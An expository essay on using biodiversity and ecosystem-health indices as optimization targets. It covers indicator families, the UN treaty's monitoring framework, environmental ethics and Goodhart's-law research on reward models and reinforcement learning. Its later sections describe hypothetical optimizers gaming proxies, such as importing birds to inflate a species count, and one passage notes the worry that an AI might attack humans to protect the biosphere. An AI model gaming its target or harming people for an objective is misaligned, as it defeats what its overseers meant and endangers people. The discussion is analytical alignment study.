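# Biodiversity and ecosystem health indices as targets for optimization

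## Nature indicators and what it means to optimize them

Biodiversity indices are numbers that summarize the condition of living nature, such as the count of species in a forest or the average change in the size of wild animal populations. Governments publish them to report on environmental treaties, and a growing number of companies use them to estimate the damage their supply chains do. Ecosystem health indices similarly score an ecosystem's condition by its activity, organization and ability to recover. People designed nearly all of these indices to describe nature. If a powerful planner, such as an advanced AI system, instead took one as its goal, the states of the world that score highest might look very little like the nature the index's designers had in mind.

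### Why biodiversity needs stand-ins

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty with 196 Parties, defines biodiversity as the variability among living organisms, including diversity within species, between species and of ecosystems. This variability cannot be measured directly. A surveyor can count the toads in a pond, but to say how varied the pond's life is, the surveyor must first decide which differences matter (genes, species, habitats) and how much weight to give each. There is no natural standard for comparing the loss of a toad population with the draining of a hectare of bog.

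In *Global metrics for terrestrial biodiversity*, Burgess, Ali and colleagues gathered 573 biodiversity measures. Of these, 214 concern ecosystems, 106 concern species and only 19 concern genes; the rest are general or cover more than one level. Of the same 573, 213 measure only the state of nature, such as habitat area or extinction risk. The others measure pressures on nature, society's responses, the benefits people receive, or a combination of these categories.

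The other difficulty is a lack of data. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List of Threatened Species, which catalogs extinction risk, covers a little over 150,000 species and lists 42,100 of them as threatened. Biologists know most about vertebrates and flowering plants, so analysts often use these groups to represent all other organisms. Burgess and colleagues consider this practice fairly robust, though they note that invertebrates and fungi sometimes follow different geographic patterns. Hardly any data exist on genetic variety within species. A typical biodiversity figure therefore measures one feature of biodiversity in a well-studied group of organisms and uses the result to represent biodiversity as a whole.

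An indicator is a measured quantity that people use to report on the state of something they cannot measure directly. An index is a single number computed from several indicators or from many observations. Both are proxies, meaning that they stand in for the thing people care about. Burgess and colleagues add that a measurement is an indicator only if someone compares it with a target or uses it to judge whether an intervention worked. For example, a measurement of tree cover in a national park becomes an indicator when the park agency cites it as evidence that protection works.

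### The main families

Six families cover most of the measures in common use.

| Family | What it observes | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Species counts | The number of species present in a stated area | Field ecologists, reserve managers |
| Population trends | The average change over time in the size of monitored wild populations (Living Planet Index, Wild Bird Index) | Conservation organizations; governments, as an optional treaty indicator |
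| Extinction risk | The movement of species between Red List risk categories (Red List Index) | Governments, under the biodiversity treaty and the UN Sustainable Development Goals |
| Intactness | How much of a place's original abundance and species composition remains (Biodiversity Intactness Index, mean species abundance) | Governments, optionally; companies and banks, in "footprint" tools |
| Integrity | How far an ecosystem keeps the composition, structure and processes of its least disturbed condition (Ecosystem Integrity Index) | Governments, optionally; land managers |
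| Natural capital | Ecosystems as assets, and the benefits they yield, sometimes in money | National statistical offices, companies |

Measures within a family can differ substantially in how analysts build them. Some add up records of individual species. Others use samples to model how farming or roads affect wildlife, then extrapolate across whole regions. A modeled figure can rise because a land-use map changed, even if no one counted any animals. Several tools that companies use to estimate their impact on nature, including the Global Biodiversity Score and the Corporate Biodiversity Footprint, rely on mean species abundance, which analysts model this way.

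Intactness measures also fail to capture how much a loss matters to the world, because they compare each place with its own past. Clearing a hectare of a widespread forest type can lower the score as much as clearing the last hectare that shelters a particular frog. Burgess and colleagues therefore want companies to pair these tools with measures based on the extinction risk of individual species.

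### The treaty's monitoring framework

The most widely agreed set of nature indicators belongs to the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in December 2022 with four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. The Convention's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Indicators* (2011) covered indicators for the previous set of targets. But *Uneven use of biodiversity indicators in 5th National Reports* found that governments used their own indicators 11 times as often as global ones, and that only a fifth of the indicators in their reports matched those the Convention recommended.

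The Parties settled on a common core of indicators, supplemented by optional ones. They adopted the first version along with the agreement itself (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Monitoring framework for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework*, 2022) and agreed on technical updates in Rome in February 2025 (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Monitoring framework for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework*, 2025). The core consists of headline indicators, a minimum set meant to capture the overall scope of each goal or target. Under the treaty, every country is asked to report them. Binary indicators count the countries that answer yes to questions such as whether they have a given policy. Component indicators are optional and cover parts of a goal that the headline indicators miss. Complementary indicators, also optional, support closer analysis of a single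 theme. Before the 2025 revision, Burgess and colleagues counted 26 headline, 58 component and 230 complementary indicators.

Goal A, which concerns the state of ecosystems, species and genetic diversity, has four headline indicators:

- the Red List of Ecosystems, which rates ecosystems by their risk of collapse
- the extent of natural ecosystems
- the Red List Index
- the proportion of populations within species that have an effective population size above 500

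Effective population size is roughly the number of breeding individuals, corrected for how unevenly they leave offspring. A population with a small effective size loses genetic variety quickly.

Most of the well-known indices are in the optional layers. The Living Planet Index, the Ecosystem Integrity Index and the Biodiversity Intactness Index are component indicators, though the Biodiversity Intactness Index was complementary until 2025. Mean species abundance and the expected loss of phylogenetic diversity (the total length of the evolutionary branches that connect a set of species) are complementary. Species richness, the number of species, was a complementary indicator for Goal A in 2022 but was no longer on that list by 2025.

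To qualify, an indicator needs public data, a method that has passed scientific review, an institution to maintain it, updates less than five years apart where possible, and enough sensitivity to detect relevant trends. These requirements are sensible for a reporting system, but none of them covers what happens to the indicator when someone tries to raise it.

### Reporting, steering and optimizing

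An index can be used for reporting, for guiding policy, or as an optimizer's goal, and the same index can be sound for one use and dangerous for another.

The treaty's indicators are used mostly for reporting. By July 2026 the treaty's secretariat had national reports from 129 Parties, which it condensed into a scorecard with one number between 0 and 1 for each target, published in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026). Indicators make up half of each score, and the other half combines countries' own judgment of their progress with how much of the global target their national targets cover. The target on climate change and ocean acidification has the highest score, 0.75, although only 18 percent of Parties supplied any quantitative data for it, a share the formula doesn't take into account. A reader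 could mistake the 0.75 for a measurement of nature, but this would have no effect beyond the misunderstanding itself as long as nobody acts to raise the score. More reports had arrived by October, when the final version came out, but the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026) still lists the data needed to track progress as one of the gaps.

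People begin to steer by an indicator when it changes what they do. At their meeting in Yerevan in October 2026, governments responded to the finding that the world is off track for its 2030 targets by agreeing on priorities for the rest of the decade, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The effect is stronger when money depends on the indicator. Burgess and colleagues point to a lending standard of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, that makes access to capital depend on biodiversity metrics and reporting. A mining company that needs such a loan has a reason to care about its score even if it has no interest in wildlife. Its managers will still go only so far to improve the score, because they have limited budgets, are subject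 to laws, face critics, and usually have some idea of what the score is for.

Those restrictions no longer apply when the index is the optimization target, the quantity that an agent, institution or program chooses its actions to raise. A strong optimizer is an agent that searches a very wide range of actions for those that score highest on its target. For example, a nature reserve's target might be the number of bird species recorded there each year. A warden with a small budget might dig a pond and let a hedge grow, which would attract more species. A strong optimizer would compare the pond with many other ways to raise the count, including flying in captive-bred birds from other continents, cutting the reserve's old forest into a patchwork of small habitats, posting observers around the clock, and loosening the rules for accepting blurred photographs as records. If importing birds would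 raise the count more than the pond would, it would import birds. It could do this without being hostile to nature or misunderstanding its instructions.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. How soon and how far the two diverge depends on the mathematics of the case, but the reserve shows the usual pattern. The warden's modest improvements raise both the count and what the warden cares about, while the more inventive ones raise only the count.

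### The biosphere in AI ethics

Value alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the right values. In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024) objects that this research deals almost entirely with human values, and that newer proposals extend it only to sentient animals. Korecki instead wants AI to follow a minimal rule of not harming the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth taken as one interdependent system.

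One version of the argument appeals only to human interests. AI should not harm humans, and harming the biosphere harms humans because they depend on its cycles of oxygen, water and food, much as an organ depends on a body. Therefore, AI should not harm the biosphere. But the extinction of an obscure beetle may harm no person, so the argument supports a rule against large-scale damage better than a rule against every loss. Korecki also offers a version that doesn't depend on human interests, in which harming the biosphere is wrong in itself if the biosphere has moral rights. That version raises the worry that an AI might attack humans because they damage the biosphere. Korecki answers that humans are part of the biosphere too, but this is only partly reassuring, because on the same account the death of individual organisms is a normal part of the biosphere's cycles.

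A rule against harm needs a definition of harm, and in defining it Korecki comes close to proposing an index. The formal definition refers to a significant reduction in the biosphere's future possibilities, and the simpler one to "an overall reduction in the number of living beings" that the biosphere's systems can support. The simpler definition works as a limit on action, since deforestation and pollution would usually breach it. It would be a poor quantity to maximize, because bacteria so outnumber animals and plants that losing every mammal would barely change the total.

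Korecki does not suggest maximizing it, and calls any use of AI to optimize the biosphere misguided because people understand so little of the processes involved. Raising one species' chances of survival can lower another's, with effects that nobody can foresee. Korecki would rather use AI to learn more, for instance by studying how animals communicate, and prefers a rule against harm to a goal of flourishing because harm is much easier to recognize. The objection to optimizing depends on how little we know, so it should weaken as ecology improves. The problem in the bird reserve would remain, because an optimizer with a perfect model of the reserve would only be quicker to find the species that raise the index with the least effort.

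Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, find that AI ethics focuses overwhelmingly on humans, mostly unintentionally, and they see two kinds of work for environmental ethicists. The first concerns AI's present effects on the environment, from the energy used in training to useful applications such as planning mosquito control to reduce both dengue fever and ecological disruption. The second concerns situations that AI might create, and it includes the question of which ethical principles people should build into AI systems. An influential answer is that AI should serve human values or interests. Baum and Owe think this may be a mistake, but they concede that alternatives may be hard to implement. For far more advanced systems, whose arrival they treat as uncertain, they regard the choice of principles as a choice about what kind of world to create.

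Existing indices are tempting because implementation is difficult. Environmental ethicists disagree about whether value lies in sentient animals, species, ecosystems or landscapes, but a program needs something it can compute, and a published index comes with data and a formula. Baum and Owe do not recommend that shortcut. They ask what moral standing "artificial biodiversity" would have if computer-based life forms became possible. This example suggests how the shortcut could fail, because if a species count did not exclude such life forms, generating them might be the easiest way to raise the count.

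### Four questions for any measure

Anyone who considers an index as a target needs to know what it counts, which values it tracks, what would maximize it, and what it leaves out. For example, the treaty's headline indicator for genetic diversity counts the share of a species' populations whose effective size exceeds 500. It tracks something valuable, the capacity of a species to adapt. Suppose a species has ten populations, four of them above the threshold, for a score of 40 percent. The score would rise if the six small populations grew past the threshold, but it would also rise if some of them died out. If five were lost, four of the remaining five would be above the threshold and the score would be 80 percent, with no population any larger than before. The indicator leaves out populations that no longer exist. A companion measure, the proportion of populations maintained within species,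 measures that loss, but it is complementary on the 2025 list, so countries may leave it out of their reports.

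## What environmental ethics values in nature

Judging which values an index tracks requires knowing what people value in nature. Philosophers have debated this question in a distinct field, environmental ethics, since the early 1970s. In 1973 Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth chopping down a tree for no good reason shortly before his death. Nobody will be left to miss the tree, so anyone who thinks the man acts wrongly seems to value the tree for its own sake. Some critics reply that he only falls short of a human ideal. Attfield (2008), in *The Ethics of the Environment*, which reprints Routley's paper, notes that others find this reply weak because something must still explain why it is wrong to be a vandal.

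Another imaginary case separates the main positions more finely. A mining company clears an old forest, digs out the ore and then rebuilds the forest. It replants the same species in the same places and brings in the same number of each animal from elsewhere, until no surveyor could find a difference. Every species in the forest also lived elsewhere, so none has died out. Any index that describes only the forest's present condition would return to its old value, but philosophers disagree about whether the world has lost something.

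### The land as a community

*The Land Ethic* (1949), by the American forester Aldo Leopold, is the founding text of ecocentrism, the view that species, ecosystems or the biosphere matter for their own sake. Leopold observed that every ethic treats the individual as a member of a community, and he proposed widening that community to include soils, waters, plants and animals. He argued that economic motives protect too little of it, since he doubted that more than 5 percent of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use. He concluded that something is right when it helps to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community" and wrong when it works against them.

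Land can have one of these qualities without another. Leopold defined the health of land as its capacity for self-renewal. He thought western Europe's land still functioned, with fertile soil and normal rivers, although farmers had turned its swampy forests into meadows and some of its large animals had vanished. Western Europe would therefore score well on a measure of self-renewal but badly on a measure of how much original wildlife remains.

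In *The land ethic*, J. Baird Callicott bases a theory of the land ethic on David Hume and Charles Darwin's view that morality grows out of social feelings. People feel sympathy for individuals and also patriotism toward their society as a whole, and Callicott argues that those who come to see the land as their community can care about it in a similar way. This would explain why conservationists who respect wildlife still kill feral animals to save a rare plant.

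One objection to the land ethic is that if the good of the forest justifies culling deer, it also seems to justify culling people, who do far more damage. The philosopher Tom Regan called such a view environmental fascism. Callicott answers that Leopold meant the land ethic to add to older duties, so human rights stay in force. In his view, when duties conflict, those to older and closer communities come first unless the other side has a stronger interest. Callicott applies this to a proposal to restrict logging in the old forests of the American Northwest. He sides with the spotted owl because it would go extinct, while the loggers, who belong to the closer community, would lose jobs, for which the public can compensate them.

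This answer works for people who hold the land ethic along with the rest of morality. It would not help with a program whose only optimization target was Leopold's rule, because that program would have no older duties. The owl example also assumes that a species has interests one can compare with a logger's, which many philosophers deny.

By Leopold's rule, the rebuilt forest is as good as the original if it can renew itself without constant tending. By Callicott's version of the rule, the mine could still be wrong. Because ecologists now think of nature as always changing, he would permit people "to disturb the biotic community only at normal spatial and temporal scales". The mine is wrong by this standard if it is larger or faster than the storms and fires that flatten patches of forest, or if mines like it come more often. Surveys of the forest before and after the mine would not be enough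 to determine whether it meets the standard.

### Organisms, experiences and lineages

Biocentrism places value in each living thing. Paul Taylor's essay *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981) starts from the idea that a thing has a good of its own if one can benefit or harm it "without reference to any other entity". A bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree, even though the tree feels and wants nothing. Taylor holds that every moral agent should give this good some weight, for the tree's own sake. On his view, the mining company is responsible for a serious harm to every tree it felled, and planting a new tree of the same species does not compensate the old one.

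Taylor says that a population also has a good, which he defines by how well its members fare on average, given their environment. A larger population is therefore not necessarily better off. If a herd of deer doubled in number and began to starve, its average good would fall despite the higher count.

Sentientists, who believe that only beings capable of experience matter morally for their own sake, agree that the bulldozer damages the tree, but they think this matters only if some being feels the effects. In the mining case, they would count the animals' fear, pain and death. If the company had moved every animal somewhere equally good and later brought them all back, a sentientist would find no loss, except perhaps to people. A sentientist would not automatically welcome a forest with more animals in it, because the animals' lives might not be good.

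In *Duties to Endangered Species* (1985), Holmes Rolston argues that a species is a form of life that each organism inherits, embodies and passes on, and that people who cause an extinction do wrong by stopping that historical flow. If only individuals counted, the death of the last forty plants of a species would be no worse in itself than the death of forty common ones, a conclusion Rolston finds unacceptable.

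The dispute affects what conservationists do. Rolston's examples of plants taking priority over animals include the killing of hundreds of rabbits on an island to protect an endangered plant, according to the lecture notes *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species (1985)*. The organization Animal Ethics criticizes a similar policy of killing ruddy ducks and hybrids to keep the rarer white-headed duck from disappearing through interbreeding. It argues that the two ducks fill the same ecological role, so the killing serves only biodiversity, at the expense of animals that can suffer.

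The rebuilt forest involves no loss on Rolston's account, because all its species survived elsewhere. Suppose instead that one beetle species had lived only there, and that the company later made new beetles from a stored DNA sequence. The species count would recover completely, but the lineage would still be broken, because the new beetles would not have inherited their form of life from living parents.

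### Whether an ecosystem has a good of its own

Leopold compared damaged land to a sick animal. If the comparison holds, people can harm a forest itself as well as the organisms in it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A thing has a good of its own if one can benefit or harm it without reference to anything else.
2. Such a thing need not have feelings, since a tree has a good of its own.
3. A tree has this good because its parts work together to keep it alive and growing.
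4. The parts of an ecosystem also work together to maintain it, as when a forest grows back after a fire.
5. An ecosystem therefore has a good of its own.
6. Whatever has a good of its own deserves moral consideration for its own sake.
7. Ecosystems therefore deserve moral consideration for their own sake.

Most critics attack the comparison between the parts of a tree and the parts of a forest. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argued in the 1980s that natural selection explains why organisms have parts with purposes. Animals have hearts because ancestors with better hearts left more offspring. This explanation doesn't apply to ecosystems under standard evolutionary theory, because they do not reproduce and compete as organisms do. Harley Cahen, in *Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems* (1988), distinguished a system's goals from the byproducts of what its parts do. After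 a fire, seedlings grow toward the light and fungi digest dead wood. The forest's recovery is a byproduct, since none of these organisms evolved to bring it about. Cahen accepted that this conclusion would change if selection acted on whole communities.

John Basl accepts this objection and raises a related one against biocentrism in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019). He argues that if a history of selection gives a tree a good of its own, then a history of design should give one to a can opener, yet few people think they have obligations to can openers. Basl concludes that having a good in this sense is not enough for moral standing, which requires sentience.

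Leopold himself noticed a flaw in the comparison with illness. He wrote that damaged land never dies but recovers at a lower level of complexity, which makes it hard to say whether the damage harmed one ecosystem or replaced it with another. In the mining case, the company has cured the forest ecosystem if it survived the clearing, but if the clearing destroyed it, the company has built a second ecosystem and the first is permanently lost. Attfield thinks it is unclear what makes something the same ecosystem.

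Rolston grants that the members of an ecosystem do not cooperate as a heart and a liver do, but he thinks it is a mistake to look for that kind of cooperation in nature at large. He values ecosystems as the processes that produce organisms and species. The ecologist Jonathan Newman rejects arguments of this type in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments* (2026). He objects that producing something valuable makes a thing useful, which is different from being valuable for its own sake.

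Newman responds to the Conguillío Statement, in which 33 ecologists say their profession has a responsibility to consider, among other things, the "intrinsic value of natural ecosystems." He distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. It may mean only that people value ecosystems for their own sake, as they value paintings. That is plainly true, but the reasons it supplies depend on those people, just as burning a painting may wrong only the people who admire it. The phrase may also mean that ecosystems have a claim on everyone, including people who care nothing for them. Newman thinks ecologists have not given the defense this stronger meaning needs. A forest can function well or badly, but in his view there is no subject for whom its functioning is good or bad.

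He adds that the stronger meaning would leave hard choices open even if someone defended it. In his example, the managers of a rainforest reserve forbid hunting and clearing by the Indigenous community that has lived there for generations. Saying that the forest and the people both have intrinsic value does not settle which should give way. Anyone who writes a policy or a formula faces this problem. Such conflicts are weak evidence against the value of ecosystems, however, because people's claims also conflict with each other, and nobody concludes from this that people lack value.

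### Wildness

Some defenders of wild places value their history, which a survey of a forest's present condition would not reveal. Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) discusses a dispute over sand mining on Fraser Island in Australia, where supporters of mining pointed to the companies' reclamation work. An official inquiry found that mining would permanently destroy the impression of a wild island even if all the plants grew back. Elliot used the term "restoration thesis" for the claim that re-creating something of equal value makes up for destroying the original.

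Elliot rejected it with an analogy from art. Someone who receives a perfect replica of a lost Vermeer has not received a Vermeer, and has reason to be disappointed. Elliot thought an engineer who claimed that two things exactly alike must be equally valuable would be assuming the point in dispute, that an object's origin cannot affect its value. He valued wilderness for its unbroken causal connection with a past that people did not shape. A fence around a national park leaves that connection intact, while the mining company breaks it, even if no visitor can tell.

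Elliot did not think everything natural is good, and gave disease as a counterexample. He accepted that people can improve a barren landscape, and he treated naturalness as one value that others may outweigh. Eric Katz went further in *The Big Lie* (1992), arguing that a restored forest is an artifact made for human purposes, and that it is a lie to call it nature. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the analogy with forgery. He separates malicious restoration, which serves as an excuse for destroying a place, from restoration that tries to repair past damage. Elliot's argument is most persuasive against the malicious kind, since volunteers who replant a ruined stream bank are not trying to deceive anyone.

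### Nature in human lives

A forest can also matter because of what it means to the people who live with it. In Newman's rainforest example, the community regards the forest as a home, an ancestor and a record of its shared memory. The rebuilt forest might supply the same timber and clean water, but it could not be the place where someone's grandparents married, at least not in the way the old forest was. Children born later might grow just as attached to the new forest, so this loss could fade, whereas the loss of wildness that concerned Elliot would not.

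### Whether biodiversity is the right thing to value

Few of these accounts treat variety as valuable in itself, yet biodiversity is the official goal of the treaty and of much conservation. Donald Maier argues in *What's So Good About Biodiversity?* (2012) that the usual reasons for valuing biodiversity fail, and he would rather people left nature alone. If variety were what mattered, the company in the mining case could improve on the original forest by adding thirty foreign orchids.

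Carlos Santana has proposed that conservation scientists drop the concept of biodiversity or use it much less. He argues that the different kinds of variety correlate too loosely to treat as a single property, and that much of what people value in nature is not variety. A river crowded with salmon, for example, is impressive because it holds so many of one kind of fish.

In *What Should Conservation Aim For?*, Davis (2024) agrees that anyone who measures biodiversity must first decide which biological differences matter most, but he keeps the concept. He compares biodiversity with health, which is good by definition although other goods can outweigh it. Diversity in a deadly virus is bad on balance because it helps the virus evade treatment. Davis holds that biodiversity is still valuable, just as health is still valuable even though the enjoyment of a drunken evening can outweigh the harm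 to it. The comparison supports biodiversity as one aim among several, but not as a sole optimization target, because a program with a single target has no other goods to weigh against it.

### Whether nature's value is a sum

Holland and O'Neill (1996), in *The Integrity of Nature Over Time*, think it is a mistake to settle this disagreement by giving each value a weight and maximizing the total. They describe a disused slate quarry in North Wales that the local council wanted to landscape. The quarry was ugly and nearly barren, so most indices would have favored the plan. But residents objected that landscaping would bury the history of their community, including the huts where the last workers had left their coats and boots. Holland and O'Neill doubt that scoring the boots and the plants separately would help anyone decide, and would instead ask how best to continue the story of the place.

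This makes history a constraint on what people may do next. It also leads Holland and O'Neill to disagree with Elliot about human influence. At Reposaari, a port in Finland, ships once dumped ballast soil from southern Europe, and seeds in the soil produced plant life unique to the area. Holland and O'Neill think it would be quite wrong to remove these plants on the grounds that people brought them. They add that a natural origin is not enough for naturalness. If conservationists froze naturally conceived panda embryos and released the grown pandas into a bamboo forest 500 years later, the animals would have a natural origin but no continuous history in the wild.

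The proposal's weakness is its vagueness. Holland and O'Neill admit that they offer no clear guidelines and that one place may have several conflicting histories. They leave such cases to the judgment of people who have studied them, and reject calculation by formula. Yet they also quote a definition of conservation as the transfer of "maximum significance" from past to future, which sounds like something to maximize. An agency that can save only one of two forests has to compare them, but it could do so without adding up scores, much as a family decides which heirlooms to keep.

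Elliot's position is easier to reconcile with a formula, because he treats naturalness as one value to weigh among others. But an optimizer could do little to raise naturalness, since planting trees and breeding birds does not change a forest's past. It could only preserve the continuity that is left. Holland and O'Neill consider too little change as disruptive as too much, so this would not mean freezing every landscape in its current state.

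A measure of nature can therefore succeed or fail on nine separate counts:

| Value | What a measure would have to track | Is there a loss in the rebuilt forest? |
|---|---|---|
| Health of the land community | Whether the land keeps its members and renews itself | No lasting loss, though the clearing may still have been wrong |
| Good of each organism | How well individual living things fare | Yes, for every organism that died |
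| Animal experience | How animals' lives feel to them | Yes, if animals suffered or died |
| Species as lineages | Whether lines of descent continue | No, because the species survived elsewhere |
| Good of the ecosystem itself (disputed) | Whether the ecosystem as a whole is better off | Only if the rebuilt forest is a different ecosystem |
| Wildness | How far people have shaped the place | Yes |
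| History | Whether changes fit the place's past | Yes |
| Relations with people | Uses, memories and attachments | Yes, for people attached to the old forest |
| Variety | Differences among living things | No |

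## Why optimizing a proxy can damage what it stands for

Goodhart's law could affect an index of any of these values. Most of the theory behind the law comes from economics, statistics and machine learning. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting the highest scores also selects for the ordinary errors that raised them. If an agency protects the ten forests with the longest species lists, some will have been chosen because they had a skilled surveyor and good weather, so the ten will on average be less exceptional than their lists suggest.

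Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest mechanism to counter, because a statistician who knows how large the errors usually are can discount high scores. Discounting corrects the agency's expectations, but if every list is equally unreliable, it shrinks all the scores in proportion and the agency still picks the same ten forests.

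Extremal Goodhart occurs when the highest scores lie outside the range where anyone has checked the proxy against the goal. In clear, nutrient-poor lakes, more algae can mean more food for fish, but in the lake with the most algae, rotting algae may have used up the oxygen and killed the fish.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Old forests contain many fallen logs, but a manager who trucks logs into a young plantation raises the log count without making the plantation any older.

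Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. A landowner who is paid for each wild orchid might set out greenhouse orchids before the count. Manheim and Garrabrant name one version after a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

### How much of a high score is error

Suppose a site's score M is the sum of its true quality G and an error X, each measured from its average, so zero is average. G and X are independent and normally distributed, with equal spread. If a site scores 10, how much of the 10 is true quality?

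Because G and X have the same distribution, an observer who knows only their sum has no reason to expect either one to be larger. The two expected values are equal and add up to 10, so each is 5. More generally, for a site that scores m,

expected quality = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, a standard measure of spread. Equal variances give m/2. If the error has only a quarter of the variance of the quality, the expected quality rises to four-fifths of the score. An agency that takes the scores at face value will be disappointed, but harder selection still pays, since a site that scores 20 has an expected quality of 10.

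This result depends on how rare large errors are. They are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than that. Errors in a bird count might have heavy tails if most counts are off by a few birds but an occasional misplaced decimal point turns 300 birds into 300,000.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimization helps can depend on the tails of the error distribution. In one of their cases, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the errors follow a power law, which has heavy tails. As the selector raises the passing score, the average quality of passing sites rises at first, then falls, and eventually returns to what a random choice would give.

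The fall occurs because power-law errors that exceed a threshold do so by an average amount proportional to that threshold. Suppose that such errors average 1.5 times the threshold, and that the passing score is 11. The best sites, with a quality of 1, need an error of at least 10 to pass. Errors that large average 15, so the best sites that pass score 16 on average. Worthless sites, with a quality of 0, need an error of at least 11, so those that pass score 16.5 on average. Among sites that pass, a higher score is therefore a sign of lower quality.

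El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart, and use weak Goodhart for cases in which further selection is merely useless. When errors are heavy-tailed, even a high correlation between score and quality can give little protection. They suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49 percent of sites can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent takes a correlation of 0.99995. If errors are normally distributed, their rough formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 would support selecting one site in about 50 billion. Heavy-tailed errors are also harmless if quality has an even heavier tail, because the highest scores then come mostly from exceptional sites.

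Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for broader classes of distribution. If the errors are independent of the goal and have sufficiently heavier tails, extreme selection on the proxy achieves no more of the goal than no selection. If the errors have light enough tails and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger. They also tested two reward models, programs that learn from human judgments to score a chatbot's answers, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Anyone using a biodiversity index would need to check its errors before assuming the same.

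These results assume that the error has nothing to do with the quality, which is often false. Birds are easier to see where the undergrowth is thin, so clearing a thicket can raise a bird count while making the habitat worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For normal distributions, they find that maximizing the score still maximizes the goal as long as quality varies more than error does. Their formula for the expected goal replaces the fraction above with

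(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2c),

where c is the covariance, which is negative when errors tend to be high at poor sites. If Var(G) is 1, Var(X) is 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, and a site that scores 10 above average is probably worse than average. In a heavy-tailed case where the largest errors occur at the poorest sites, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the expected goal falls all the way to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case with no minimum, in which the harm grows without limit.

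### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

A proxy can do damage even if every number in it is accurate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes and make the following assumptions:

- People value each attribute, and more of it is always better.
- The attributes compete, in that more of any one uses up more of a limited shared resource.
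- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.
- The optimizer pushes the proxy as high as it can go and settles on a final state.

They prove that every omitted attribute then ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimizing.

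Suppose an island has 900 hectares of land. People value its wetland, meadow and old forest, each by the square root of its area, so the first hectares of a habitat matter most. The island's index uses the same formula but omits the forest, which nobody has mapped. A planner starts with 700 hectares of forest and converts it in equal parts to wetland and meadow.

| Wetland (ha) | Meadow (ha) | Forest (ha) | Index | True value |
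|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 700 | 20.0 | 46.5 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 34.6 | 52.0 |
| 400 | 400 | 100 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| 450 | 450 | 0 | 42.4 | 42.4 |

At first the conversion raises the true value, because the island had too little wetland and meadow. The true value peaks at 300 hectares of each habitat and ends lower than it started. The last step raises the index by 2.4 points but lowers the true value by 7.6.

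The theorem guarantees that the forest disappears, but not that people are worse off. If people valued the forest at only a fifth of the rate above, true value would rise from 25.3 to 42.4 as the forest was cleared. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that harm is certain under two further conditions. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

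Optimizing an index may still do damage even if the index includes everything people value, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study proxies that rise with every valued attribute but weigh the attributes against each other differently than people do, a kind of proxy that the earlier model left out. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the range of possible states is bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind will drive value down to a given level or lower exactly when the value of some efficient state is at or below that level.

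On the island, every plan that uses all 900 hectares is efficient, including one that turns the whole island into wetland, with a true value of only 30. A simple index that awards 1.01 points per hectare of wetland and 1 point per hectare of meadow or forest would rank this plan highest, because replacing meadow or forest with wetland always raises the score. Simple additive scores are common, so this mistake is realistic.

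Optimizing such an index could never leave the island in its worst state, 900 hectares of bare ground, because planting anything would raise the score. Cross and colleagues find that total catastrophe requires an unusual set of possible states, including one that, compared with each alternative, is better in some respects and worse in others. They stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, not how likely a designer is to end up with one.

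### Measuring the effect in trained agents

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used simulations to measure how often proxies fail. Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try actions and rewarding some of them. The researchers built small artificial worlds, such as grids that the program crosses one square at a time, and gave each a random true reward. They blended the true reward with a second random reward to make proxies of varying accuracy, then optimized each proxy increasingly hard while tracking the true reward.

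They scaled the true reward from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best) and measured how far it had fallen from its peak by the end of optimization. Across 30,400 data points, they found a drop in 19.3 percent of experiments. This counts against the idea that an imperfect proxy always turns harmful, but it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because real designers don't choose rewards at random.

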